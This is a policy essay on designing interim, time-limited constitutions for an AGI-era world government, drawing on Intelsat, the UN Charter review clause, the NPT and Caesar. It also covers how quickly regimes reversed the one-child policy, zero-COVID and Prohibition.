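Yudkowsky suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and this rule could apply to living people as well as imagined ones. A constitution might let a third of the world's regions suspend the machine's new projects, but require three-quarters to approve a change to its goals. A minority could then stop a mistake early without gaining control of the machine. The suspension would have to leave food, power and medicine untouched, or the minority could threaten to cut them off unless everyone else met its demands.

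## Giving founding arrangements an end date

A singleton's safeguards have to be in place when it begins, and its founders may have little time to think about them. The founders could limit the damage from a hasty founding by agreeing on rules that last only a few years and committing to negotiate permanent ones later.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

The founders may not intend to create a world government. *AGI and World Government* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could become one. It assumes that people can get AGI to pursue the goals they choose. The project would have to choose those goals, and the obvious arrangement is for its governing board to settle unclear cases and approve any changes. The board would then control the AGI and any systems the AGI built.

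If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project could pull far ahead of everyone else. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop others from developing superintelligence. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

A private company is the least likely to get this far, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. An alliance that included the chipmaking countries would have less to fear from such threats, so it would be the hardest project for outsiders to check. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer such an alliance because its members could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

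They describe their note as work in progress from a line of research with no planned continuation. They hold its recommendations weakly, and argue that the risk of an accidental world government makes certain terms more attractive, but not that those terms are best overall.

### Terms for an interim government

MacAskill and Hadshar want governments rather than companies to lead the AGI project, and a coalition of democracies rather than all countries to govern it. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy. Most controversially, they argue that a global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

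They also argue from moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This may be a fair way to think about the range of values a government takes into account, but it is less reassuring about error correction, because most of humanity would have to live with the coalition's mistakes without being able to vote out the people responsible.

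Each country's votes would be fixed, because otherwise a country could gain power by using AGI to increase its population very quickly, with digital citizens or artificial wombs. Votes would also be weighted, because with one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. But fixed weights become unfair as populations change. Suppose two members start with equal populations and equal votes, and one's population grows by 3 percent a year while the other's stays the same. After fifty years, a citizen of the growing country has less than a quarter of the voting power of a citizen of the other. An end date gives the members an occasion to reset the weights, if those with too many votes agree.

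A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders, or the United States by itself, could therefore block a major decision.

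The treaty would be interim. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, so whoever appointed the committee could influence when the five years began. Five years could also be a long time if technology advanced as quickly as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible.

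MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the project. He explains in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026) that he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI's improvement of its own software will have fairly modest effects, and that companies will work out how to control AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

### How Intelsat replaced its first agreement

The draft treaty is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in this technology and wanted a quick victory in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It negotiated with a small group of allies, who accepted American dominance in return for a commitment to renegotiate. The countries signed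 the interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress authorised the project.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report, and the members were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970. The new agreement had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to influence general policy.

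The allies had some power even in the interim period. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so European countries could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

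The timetable worked at first. The United States circulated its first proposals in October 1967, more than a year before the report was due. The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened the following February. The delegates then took two more years to agree, and did so after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The new agreement came into force in February 1973, about three years late.

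| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager of the system | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |
| Assembly with one vote per country | None | Created |

The United States had proposed a cap of 50 percent in 1967, so it gave up more than it first offered. It had also tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, and the agreement helped because the interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them. This kept the satellites running during the talks, but it also meant that the United States, as the dominant member, lost nothing by prolonging the talks.

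### The review conference that never met

The founders of the United Nations also provided for a possible review of its Charter. Many smaller countries at the San Francisco conference in 1945 disliked the veto that the Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council, so Article 109 allowed for a review conference. If none had been held before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. Approval would require a simple majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven members of the Security Council.

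In 1955 the UN General Assembly decided in principle to hold a conference to review the Charter at an "appropriate" time, and set up a committee to choose the date. The committee never chose one, and the conference has still not met. Members have amended the Charter by the ordinary procedure, for instance to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, but the veto remains.

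Intelsat's members had to hold their conference by a certain date, and a named government had to convene it, whereas the UN's members only had to consider holding one. A firmer deadline might have produced a conference in 1955, but probably not a new Charter, since any amendment needs the approval of all five permanent members. Those members had no reason to expect a better deal from a review, and the Cold War had left them with little to agree on.

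The United States could also have refused to sign a new Intelsat agreement, but it had stronger reasons to compromise. The system needed ground stations in other countries, and an international body with one vote per country allocated the radio frequencies. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, and a member could leave on three months' notice. The United States also wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, a motive that a singleton would lack because it would have no rival.

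An AGI project might lack the other pressures too. Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies more than it did in the 1960s, since it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. But this dependence could end once the United States had its own chip industry or enough chips to build AGI. The allies' bargaining power would then be greatest when they signed the interim agreement and much weaker by the time it was due to be replaced. If the American lead grew during the interim period, the United States would have less reason to promise a renegotiation or to keep that promise.

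### Lock-in escape velocity

The most serious danger for any interim government is that its leaders will use each term to secure a longer one. MacAskill himself describes this in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), where he imagines world leaders who can entrench themselves for only ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will stay for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Nobody needs to have planned permanent rule at the start, and society may pass the point of no return long before anyone has the technology to rule forever.

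Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power during a ten-year first term, and each term is twice as long as the last. If the risk remains 10 percent per term, they have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and will eventually lose power. If they use each term to halve the risk in the next, their chance of surviving ten terms is 81 percent, and it barely falls however many more terms follow.

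Julius Caesar's dictatorships followed this pattern. He held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, then was appointed for about a year in 48, for ten years in 46 and for life in early 44. Roman tradition had limited a dictator to six months, but by then Caesar controlled the armies. A group of senators killed him within weeks of the last appointment, and the republic did not recover.

Members may extend a temporary arrangement without any power grab, because they think it works. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for twenty-five years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they made it permanent. Most of them thought, with good reason, that it had made the world safer. But the countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make a later extension depend on disarmament by those that had them. An interim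 world government that kept the peace for five years could be popular for equally good reasons, and its members might make it permanent before its faults appeared.

### What an end date has to bind

A deadline in a treaty has little force unless the people in charge lose something by missing it. The deadline clause in MacAskill's draft doesn't specify what happens if the deadline is missed. If the old rules continued, the United States would keep its 52 percent and could block any successor arrangement that needed a two-thirds majority.

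The strongest default is for the interim body to dissolve. Whether this helps the weaker members depends on who holds the machines. Suppose cooperation produces 100 units a year, and the interim rules give 60 to the leading country and 40 to the others. If talks fail, each side gets what it can secure alone. If they reach a deal, each side gets that amount plus half the gain from cooperation.

| If talks fail | Leader gets | Others get | Deal they would reach |
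|---|---|---|---|
| The interim rules continue | 60 | 40 | 60 to 40 |
| The body dissolves and the members share the machines | 30 | 20 | 55 to 45 |
| The body dissolves and the leader keeps the machines | 60 | 5 | 77.5 to 22.5 |

Dissolving the body improves the others' position only if they hold enough of what the body needs. Otherwise, dissolution leaves them worse off than if the interim rules had continued.

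Forethought's draft would spread these resources. Half the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the AI models and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to act together. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed share of the chips.

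Kill switches also create a risk of needless shutdowns. If each of nine founders has a 1 percent chance per year of using its switch for a bad reason, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 36 percent. The switches may also be useless when they are needed, if the project has built computers that the founders don't know about. Forethought lists as an open question whether anyone could enforce commitments once one member had a decisive advantage.

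Dissolution could be dangerous if the interim body were guarding nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. A designer might prefer a default that weakens the leading country without leaving the weapons or pathogens unguarded. For instance, that country's share of the votes could fall automatically by 3 percentage points for each year the members missed the deadline. A country that began with 52 percent would reach Intelsat's cap of 40 percent after four years. The leading country would lose votes by stalling, though the other members might then stall instead.

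The members also have to restrict extensions. If a simple majority could extend the interim period, a country with 52 percent of the votes could do so alone. One rule would allow each extension to last at most half as long as the period before it. An interim government whose first term was five years could then never last more than ten years, however often the members renewed it. In MacAskill's example, by contrast, every term is longer than the last. The rule works only if the interim government can't change it.

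The founding treaty has to set the process for adopting a successor in advance, while nobody yet knows who will benefit from it. It can specify who convenes the conference, who may attend, what majority can adopt a new constitution, and what happens to the army, the computers and the money. Intelsat relied on its dominant member to convene the conference. A world government would be safer if any of several members could do so, in case the dominant member refused. The interim body should also leave some permanent decisions to its successor. If it permanently gave away the resources of space in its third year, a new constitution in its fifth would come too late to change that.

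AI might help enforce the deadline. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, and the treaty could be temporary. Founders could design the interim government's AI police and military systems to stop obeying it after a certain date. They would have to trust that nobody would retrain the systems before then, and the systems would need a reliable way to recognise a legitimate successor.

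Some proposed agreements would end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. A condition makes sense here because a date could arrive while the danger was still as great. But whoever judges whether the condition is met can keep the agreement going. A government with wide powers would be safer with both, ending on a fixed date unless people outside the government agreed that the danger remained.

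### Postponing the final choices

Interim arrangements apply the broader idea that people should put off permanent decisions until they are wiser. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would plausibly have very little risk of extinction or similar catastrophe, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open and careful ways of making major decisions. One proposal for reaching such a state is the "long reflection", which he and the philosopher Toby Ord have defended. People would first make themselves safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has written that this could be worth spending many centuries on.

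Goldstein and Salib think both ideas sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries, and growth on that scale transforms a society. If people spent those centuries preparing for radical change, someone would have to stop the change from happening first, which might mean banning AI development or the settlement of space. If the long reflection only means that people keep arguing and revising their views, it is unclear what the proposal adds, since liberal societies have been doing that for centuries.

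AI might do the reflecting instead, completing millions of years of thought in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if people rejected its conclusions. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but an AI that could only publish its arguments might persuade hardly anyone.

Goldstein and Salib object to the formal definition of viatopia, which requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of the best feasible future. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power and reach this threshold, but would have only a 20 percent chance of success. A liberal society would be certain to reach 45 percent. The seizure of power has an expected value of only 10 percent, yet it is the only option that could achieve viatopia as formally defined. This counts against trying to maximise the chance of crossing the threshold. MacAskill can define viatopia by a threshold without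 recommending that, and Goldstein and Salib say they aren't sure which option his view favours.

The long reflection is harder to defend, particularly for a singleton, because a world government that banned risky changes for centuries would need great power to enforce the ban, and that power would outlast many generations of leaders. The ban would also prevent some of the experiments people need to find out which ways of living are better, since debate alone can't show how an untried society would work. A narrower version would postpone only irreversible changes, such as a permanent division of space, and let regions try almost everything else.

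MacAskill had already suggested a way to avoid committing the world to centuries of delay. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes how the country leading in AI could pause development for one month, then decide whether it needs another. Alternatively, it could invite every country to a month-long convention on how to govern the world after AGI, where delegates would adopt a one-year constitution. The process would continue for as long as people found it useful, which might be months or thousands of years.

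These steps have the same form as lock-in escape velocity, in which short commitments lead to longer ones. As Jacob Watts commented on the post, conventions of increasing length could themselves be a gradual slide into lock-in. OscarD, another commenter, noted that people who oppose a long pause may reject a one-month pause because they can see that it might lead to a longer one. In Caesar's case, opponents could not safely refuse the next extension. A temporary constitution stays temporary only if the delegates can refuse to renew it and their countries can still govern themselves afterward.

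## Measuring how long a central order takes to reverse a mistake

A constitution can promise free speech and regular renewal without anyone being able to use them. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, and over the next two years Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people. A better guide to whether an order can correct itself is how long its past mistakes lasted and what held up their correction. The delay has four parts:

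- **Harm to warning.** This runs until someone gives a public warning based on the policy's results. If it is long, nobody is measuring the harm or people are afraid to report it.
- **Warning to admission.** This runs until an official body says publicly that the policy is failing.
- **Admission to decision.** If officials admit the failure but the policy continues, someone with the power to block a change is probably using it.
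- **Decision to change.** This runs until the rule stops applying.

The warning has to rest on results because nearly every policy has critics before it starts.

### Three mistakes and their dates

China's government introduced the **one-child policy** in September 1980 as a temporary measure. Most of the fall in Chinese birth rates had already happened by then, under a milder policy, according to *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016). In 1983, a year with about 21 million births, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many against the patient's will.

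By 2000, Chinese women were having too few children to keep the population stable. In April 2004, and again in 2009 and 2015, a group of Chinese demographers appealed to the government to relax the one-child policy. Wang and colleagues think the change came at least a decade late, though Wang and Gu were leading members of that group. They blame leaders who had tied their legitimacy to population control, and a bureaucracy that had grown up around enforcing it. Lee, in an article for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, estimates that the bureaucracy had half a million employees and 85 million part-timers.

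China's government moved to end the one-child policy without a sudden crisis forcing it to. In March 2013 it merged the family planning commission with the health ministry, and eight months later it allowed a second child if either parent was an only child. More than 11 million couples qualified, but only about 15 percent had applied by August 2015. A pilot study in Jiangsu province and Yicheng's long trial of a two-child rule had both pointed to low uptake years earlier. Thailand's fertility had also fallen from 5.6 children per woman in 1970 to 2.1 in 1990 without a one-child rule, but this did not lead China's leaders to act sooner. They ended the policy in October 2015 without calling it a mistake, and one official told Beijing Review that family planning had effectively curbed population growth. The state kept a limit of two children, then raised it to three in 2021.

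Zero-COVID, China's policy of stamping out every outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns, was not a mistake at first. Project Syndicate's *The Zero-COVID Revolution?* cites the economist Shang-Jin Wei, who thinks the policy may have saved at least a million lives. It began to fail in January 2022, when the more infectious Omicron variant reached Tianjin. By March, more people were calling for China to live with the virus.

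In *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, Pei (2023) traces what the leadership did next. On 17 March Xi Jinping told the party's top committee that perseverance was victory. On 5 May he called for a struggle against anyone who questioned the policy. After that, a local official who stocked up on fever medicine or added hospital beds risked looking disloyal. The leadership first eased the rules on 10 November, soon after a party congress gave Xi a third term. Protests against lockdowns broke out on 26 November. A commentary in the next day's *People's Daily* promised to maintain zero-COVID, but another under the same pen name a day later did not mention the policy. From this and two similar clues, Pei infers that Xi decided to end the policy on 27 November. The restrictions ended on 8 December.

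Pei thinks the economic cost and the failure to contain Omicron mattered most, and that the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* (Zheng, 2023) also reports that leaders of major economic regions had described dire conditions to the central leadership. These explanations are partly guesswork, because outsiders can't be sure what changed the leaders' minds (The Japan Times, 2022). Australia and New Zealand had given up similar policies in 2021, but China's leaders did not use the time to learn from them. They did reportedly fly in experts from Hong Kong in early November to judge whether reopening was feasible (*Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn*, The Diplomat, 2023).

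**Prohibition** banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks in the United States from January 1920. Drinking fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent, according to estimates by Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel. But the illegal trade brought gang violence and corruption. New York State gave an early warning in June 1923, when it repealed its own enforcement law and left the job to federal agents. In January 1931 a commission appointed by President Herbert Hoover described widespread evasion but still advised against repeal.

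Repealing Prohibition required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so any thirteen states could have blocked it. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Then the Depression cut income tax receipts, a legal drinks trade offered the prospect of revenue and jobs, and voters in November 1932 backed candidates who favoured repeal. Congress proposed it in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by December. Campaigners had pointed to Canadian provinces that replaced their bans with government-run shops. More than a dozen American states later set up similar systems, so the Canadian example probably influenced what replaced Prohibition more than it helped bring about repeal.

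| | One-child policy | Zero-COVID | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to warning | 23 years 7 months | 2 months | 3 years 5 months |
| Warning to admission | No admission | No admission | 7 years 7 months |
| Admission to decision | – | – | 2 years 1 month |
| Warning to decision, in total | 11 years 6 months | 8 months | 9 years 8 months |
| Decision to change | 2 months | 11 days | 10 months |
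| Harm to change | 35 years 3 months | 11 months | 13 years 11 months |

The dates of the warnings are the most open to dispute. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a party school in Shanxi, criticised the one-child policy before it began and later won permission for the Yicheng trial. Counting his trial as the warning would shift nearly nineteen years from the "harm to warning" interval to the "warning to decision" interval.

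Each government took much longer to decide on a reversal after the warning than to carry it out, so making the administration more efficient would alone have saved little time. The political calendar mattered more. The coming party congress gave China's leaders a reason to delay changing course in 2022, while an election hastened the end of Prohibition.

A short lag can also be a bad sign. China's chief epidemiologist estimated that 80 percent of the population caught the virus within about six weeks of reopening. The government counted almost 60,000 deaths in hospitals, but estimates of the total from some academic models ranged from 1 to 1.5 million. If the government had spent three more months vaccinating old people and stocking medicines, it would have scored worse in the table and probably saved many lives. Any score for speed should therefore come with an estimate of the harm the reversal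 caused.

### What three cases cannot prove

These cases can't show which kind of government corrects itself faster. Prohibition lasted less than half as long as the one-child policy but about fifteen times as long as zero-COVID lasted after Omicron arrived. The policies were also very different, and both China and the United States had neighbours, so the table can't show how long a singleton would have taken.

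A more basic problem is that all three policies ended. Choosing famous reversals leaves out every mistake still in force, and a singleton's worst mistakes might be ones that stay in force. A fair study would list failing policies before anyone knew their fate, follow each one, and count any still in force when the study ended as having lasted at least until then.

### Whether democracies reverse course sooner

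Bluhm, de Crombrugghe and Szirmai (2014), in *Do Weak Institutions Prolong Crises?*, used a design like this for economic slumps. They searched the records of 138 countries from 1950 to 2008 for sharp breaks in periods of growth, and found 58 slumps. They timed each decline from its start to its lowest point, and marked a slump as unfinished if income had not returned to its old level by the end of the data. Declines lasted longer in countries with weak institutions, particularly if they were also ethnically divided. A later version, Bluhm, de Crombrugghe and Szirmai (2020), covers 145 countries up to 2014 and links longer and deeper declines to weaker constraints on the executive.

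This is some evidence for giving courts and parliaments real power over a world government. But a slump may start with a fall in the price of copper rather than a bad policy, so the study measures how countries cope with trouble in general, not just whether they admit mistakes. Countries with strong institutions may also differ in other ways that help them recover.

Other researchers look for delay in government budgets. If the need for flood defences grows by 5 units a year, a government that adjusts its spending every year, one year late, is always 5 units short. One that ignores the problem for ten years and then catches up in a single jump is 27.5 units short on average. Budgets with many tiny changes and a few huge ones may therefore indicate late correction. L-kurtosis measures this pattern. It is 0.123 for normally distributed changes and approaches 1 in the most extreme cases.

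In theory, autocrats could reverse mistakes faster or more slowly than democracies. They have fewer opponents who can block a change, but they also hear less about what is going wrong. *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) compared freer and less free periods within the same four countries.

| L-kurtosis of budget changes | Less free period | Freer period |
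|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 |
| Malta | 0.652 (British rule) | 0.569 (home rule), 0.483 (independence) |

Budgets were less jumpy in every freer period, which suggests that better information outweighs the autocrat's freedom to act. But the differences are modest, and smaller than those between countries. For example, budgets were less jumpy in Russia's less free period than in Turkey's freer one. Brazil's result also reverses on ordinary kurtosis, which a few extreme values can dominate.

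*Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism* (Chan and Zhao, 2016) reports a much wider gap. Across 28 Chinese regions between 1995 and 2012, L-kurtosis averaged 0.87, compared with about 0.40 for American states. Budgets changed less abruptly in Chinese regions with more labour disputes, perhaps because officials learned from the unrest about problems that the press could not report. The correlation is fairly weak, and a jump in spending might reflect a leader's new enthusiasm rather than a correction.

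Research on war suggests that it also matters who makes the decision. Croco argues that leaders held responsible for a war tend to prolong it even when it seems bound to fail, and Prorok makes a similar argument about civil wars. Suppose a president who started a war has a 10 percent chance of keeping office if she makes peace now and a 20 percent chance if she fights on, so she fights on. A successor whom nobody blames might have a 70 percent chance if he makes peace, so he does. Xi is a partial exception, because he reversed a policy he had taken personal credit for. But he began to ease it only after securing his third term, when admitting failure was less dangerous to him.

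Hardly any of this work measures how long governments take to abandon a failed policy. *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus* found that autocracies reached their strictest pandemic measures sooner, but it did not study how soon they lifted them. At an August conference, van den Dool and Zohlnhöfer (2025) were still discussing what policy differences to expect between regime types. The existing evidence suggests that free information and constraints on leaders help governments correct mistakes, but it isn't enough to estimate how many years either would save.

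### Checks and how a regime could pass them

A world order could rehearse reversals. Each year it would pick a policy at random, suspend it in a few regions and time how long officials took to restore the previous arrangement. This would reveal whether the old manuals, equipment and skills still existed. But a regime could pass by including only harmless policies in the draw, or by keeping a special team that was good only at rehearsals. The bank Dexia passed European regulators' stress tests in July 2011, but governments had to rescue it that October. Rehearsals also mainly test the step from decision to change, which was short in all three cases above. A more useful test would require an assembly to vote, on a fixed date, on whether to keep a policy that the current leaders had introduced, though a loyal majority could make even that vote a formality.

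Auditors whose funding the government can't cut could measure the lags in real cases. The easiest way for the government to make a lag look shorter is to move its starting date. If official historians date the failure of zero-COVID from 10 November 2022, when the leadership first eased it, the party would seem to have corrected its mistake in four weeks. Protected funding won't prevent this if the centre chooses the auditors or supplies all their data. A second body, answering to regions that the governing party doesn't control, could publish its own dates so that readers could compare them with the official ones.

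The order should also keep a public record of abandoned policies, stating the harm each one did, who warned about it and why it ended. The American constitution works a little like this, since it still contains both the amendment that created Prohibition and the one that repealed it. In China, by contrast, the phrase "dynamic zero-COVID" disappeared from official announcements, and by February 2023 the leadership was calling its exit from the pandemic a miracle in human history. But a regime could keep a long record that looks honest while protecting its worst mistakes. Suppose it has made a hundred mistakes, reversed ninety minor ones within a year each, and kept ten disastrous ones for thirty years. Because the record covers only abandoned policies, the average reversal time in it would be less than a year. To prevent this, critics outside the government would have to be able to add policies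 still in force that they think have failed.

Trials that never fail are another warning sign. If four in ten honest trials fail, the chance of twenty successes in a row is about 1 in 27,000. Such a run would suggest that officials were rigging the trials, hiding failures or testing only what they already knew would work. China's central ministries would pass this check because they dropped nearly half of their trials, even though they chose sites in a biased way. A regime that knew about the check could also run a few trials of ideas nobody wanted and let them fail. Asking when a trial last stopped something the top leader had publicly supported would reveal more.

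Inspectors could also track what happened to people who gave correct warnings. Zhang Wenhong, a well-known infectious-disease doctor in Shanghai, wrote in July 2021 that the world would have to learn to live with the virus. Nationalists attacked him online, and his university investigated his doctoral thesis for plagiarism before clearing him. A regime could improve its record on this measure by promoting a few critics who were right about something minor, so inspectors should look at those whose warnings embarrassed the people in power.
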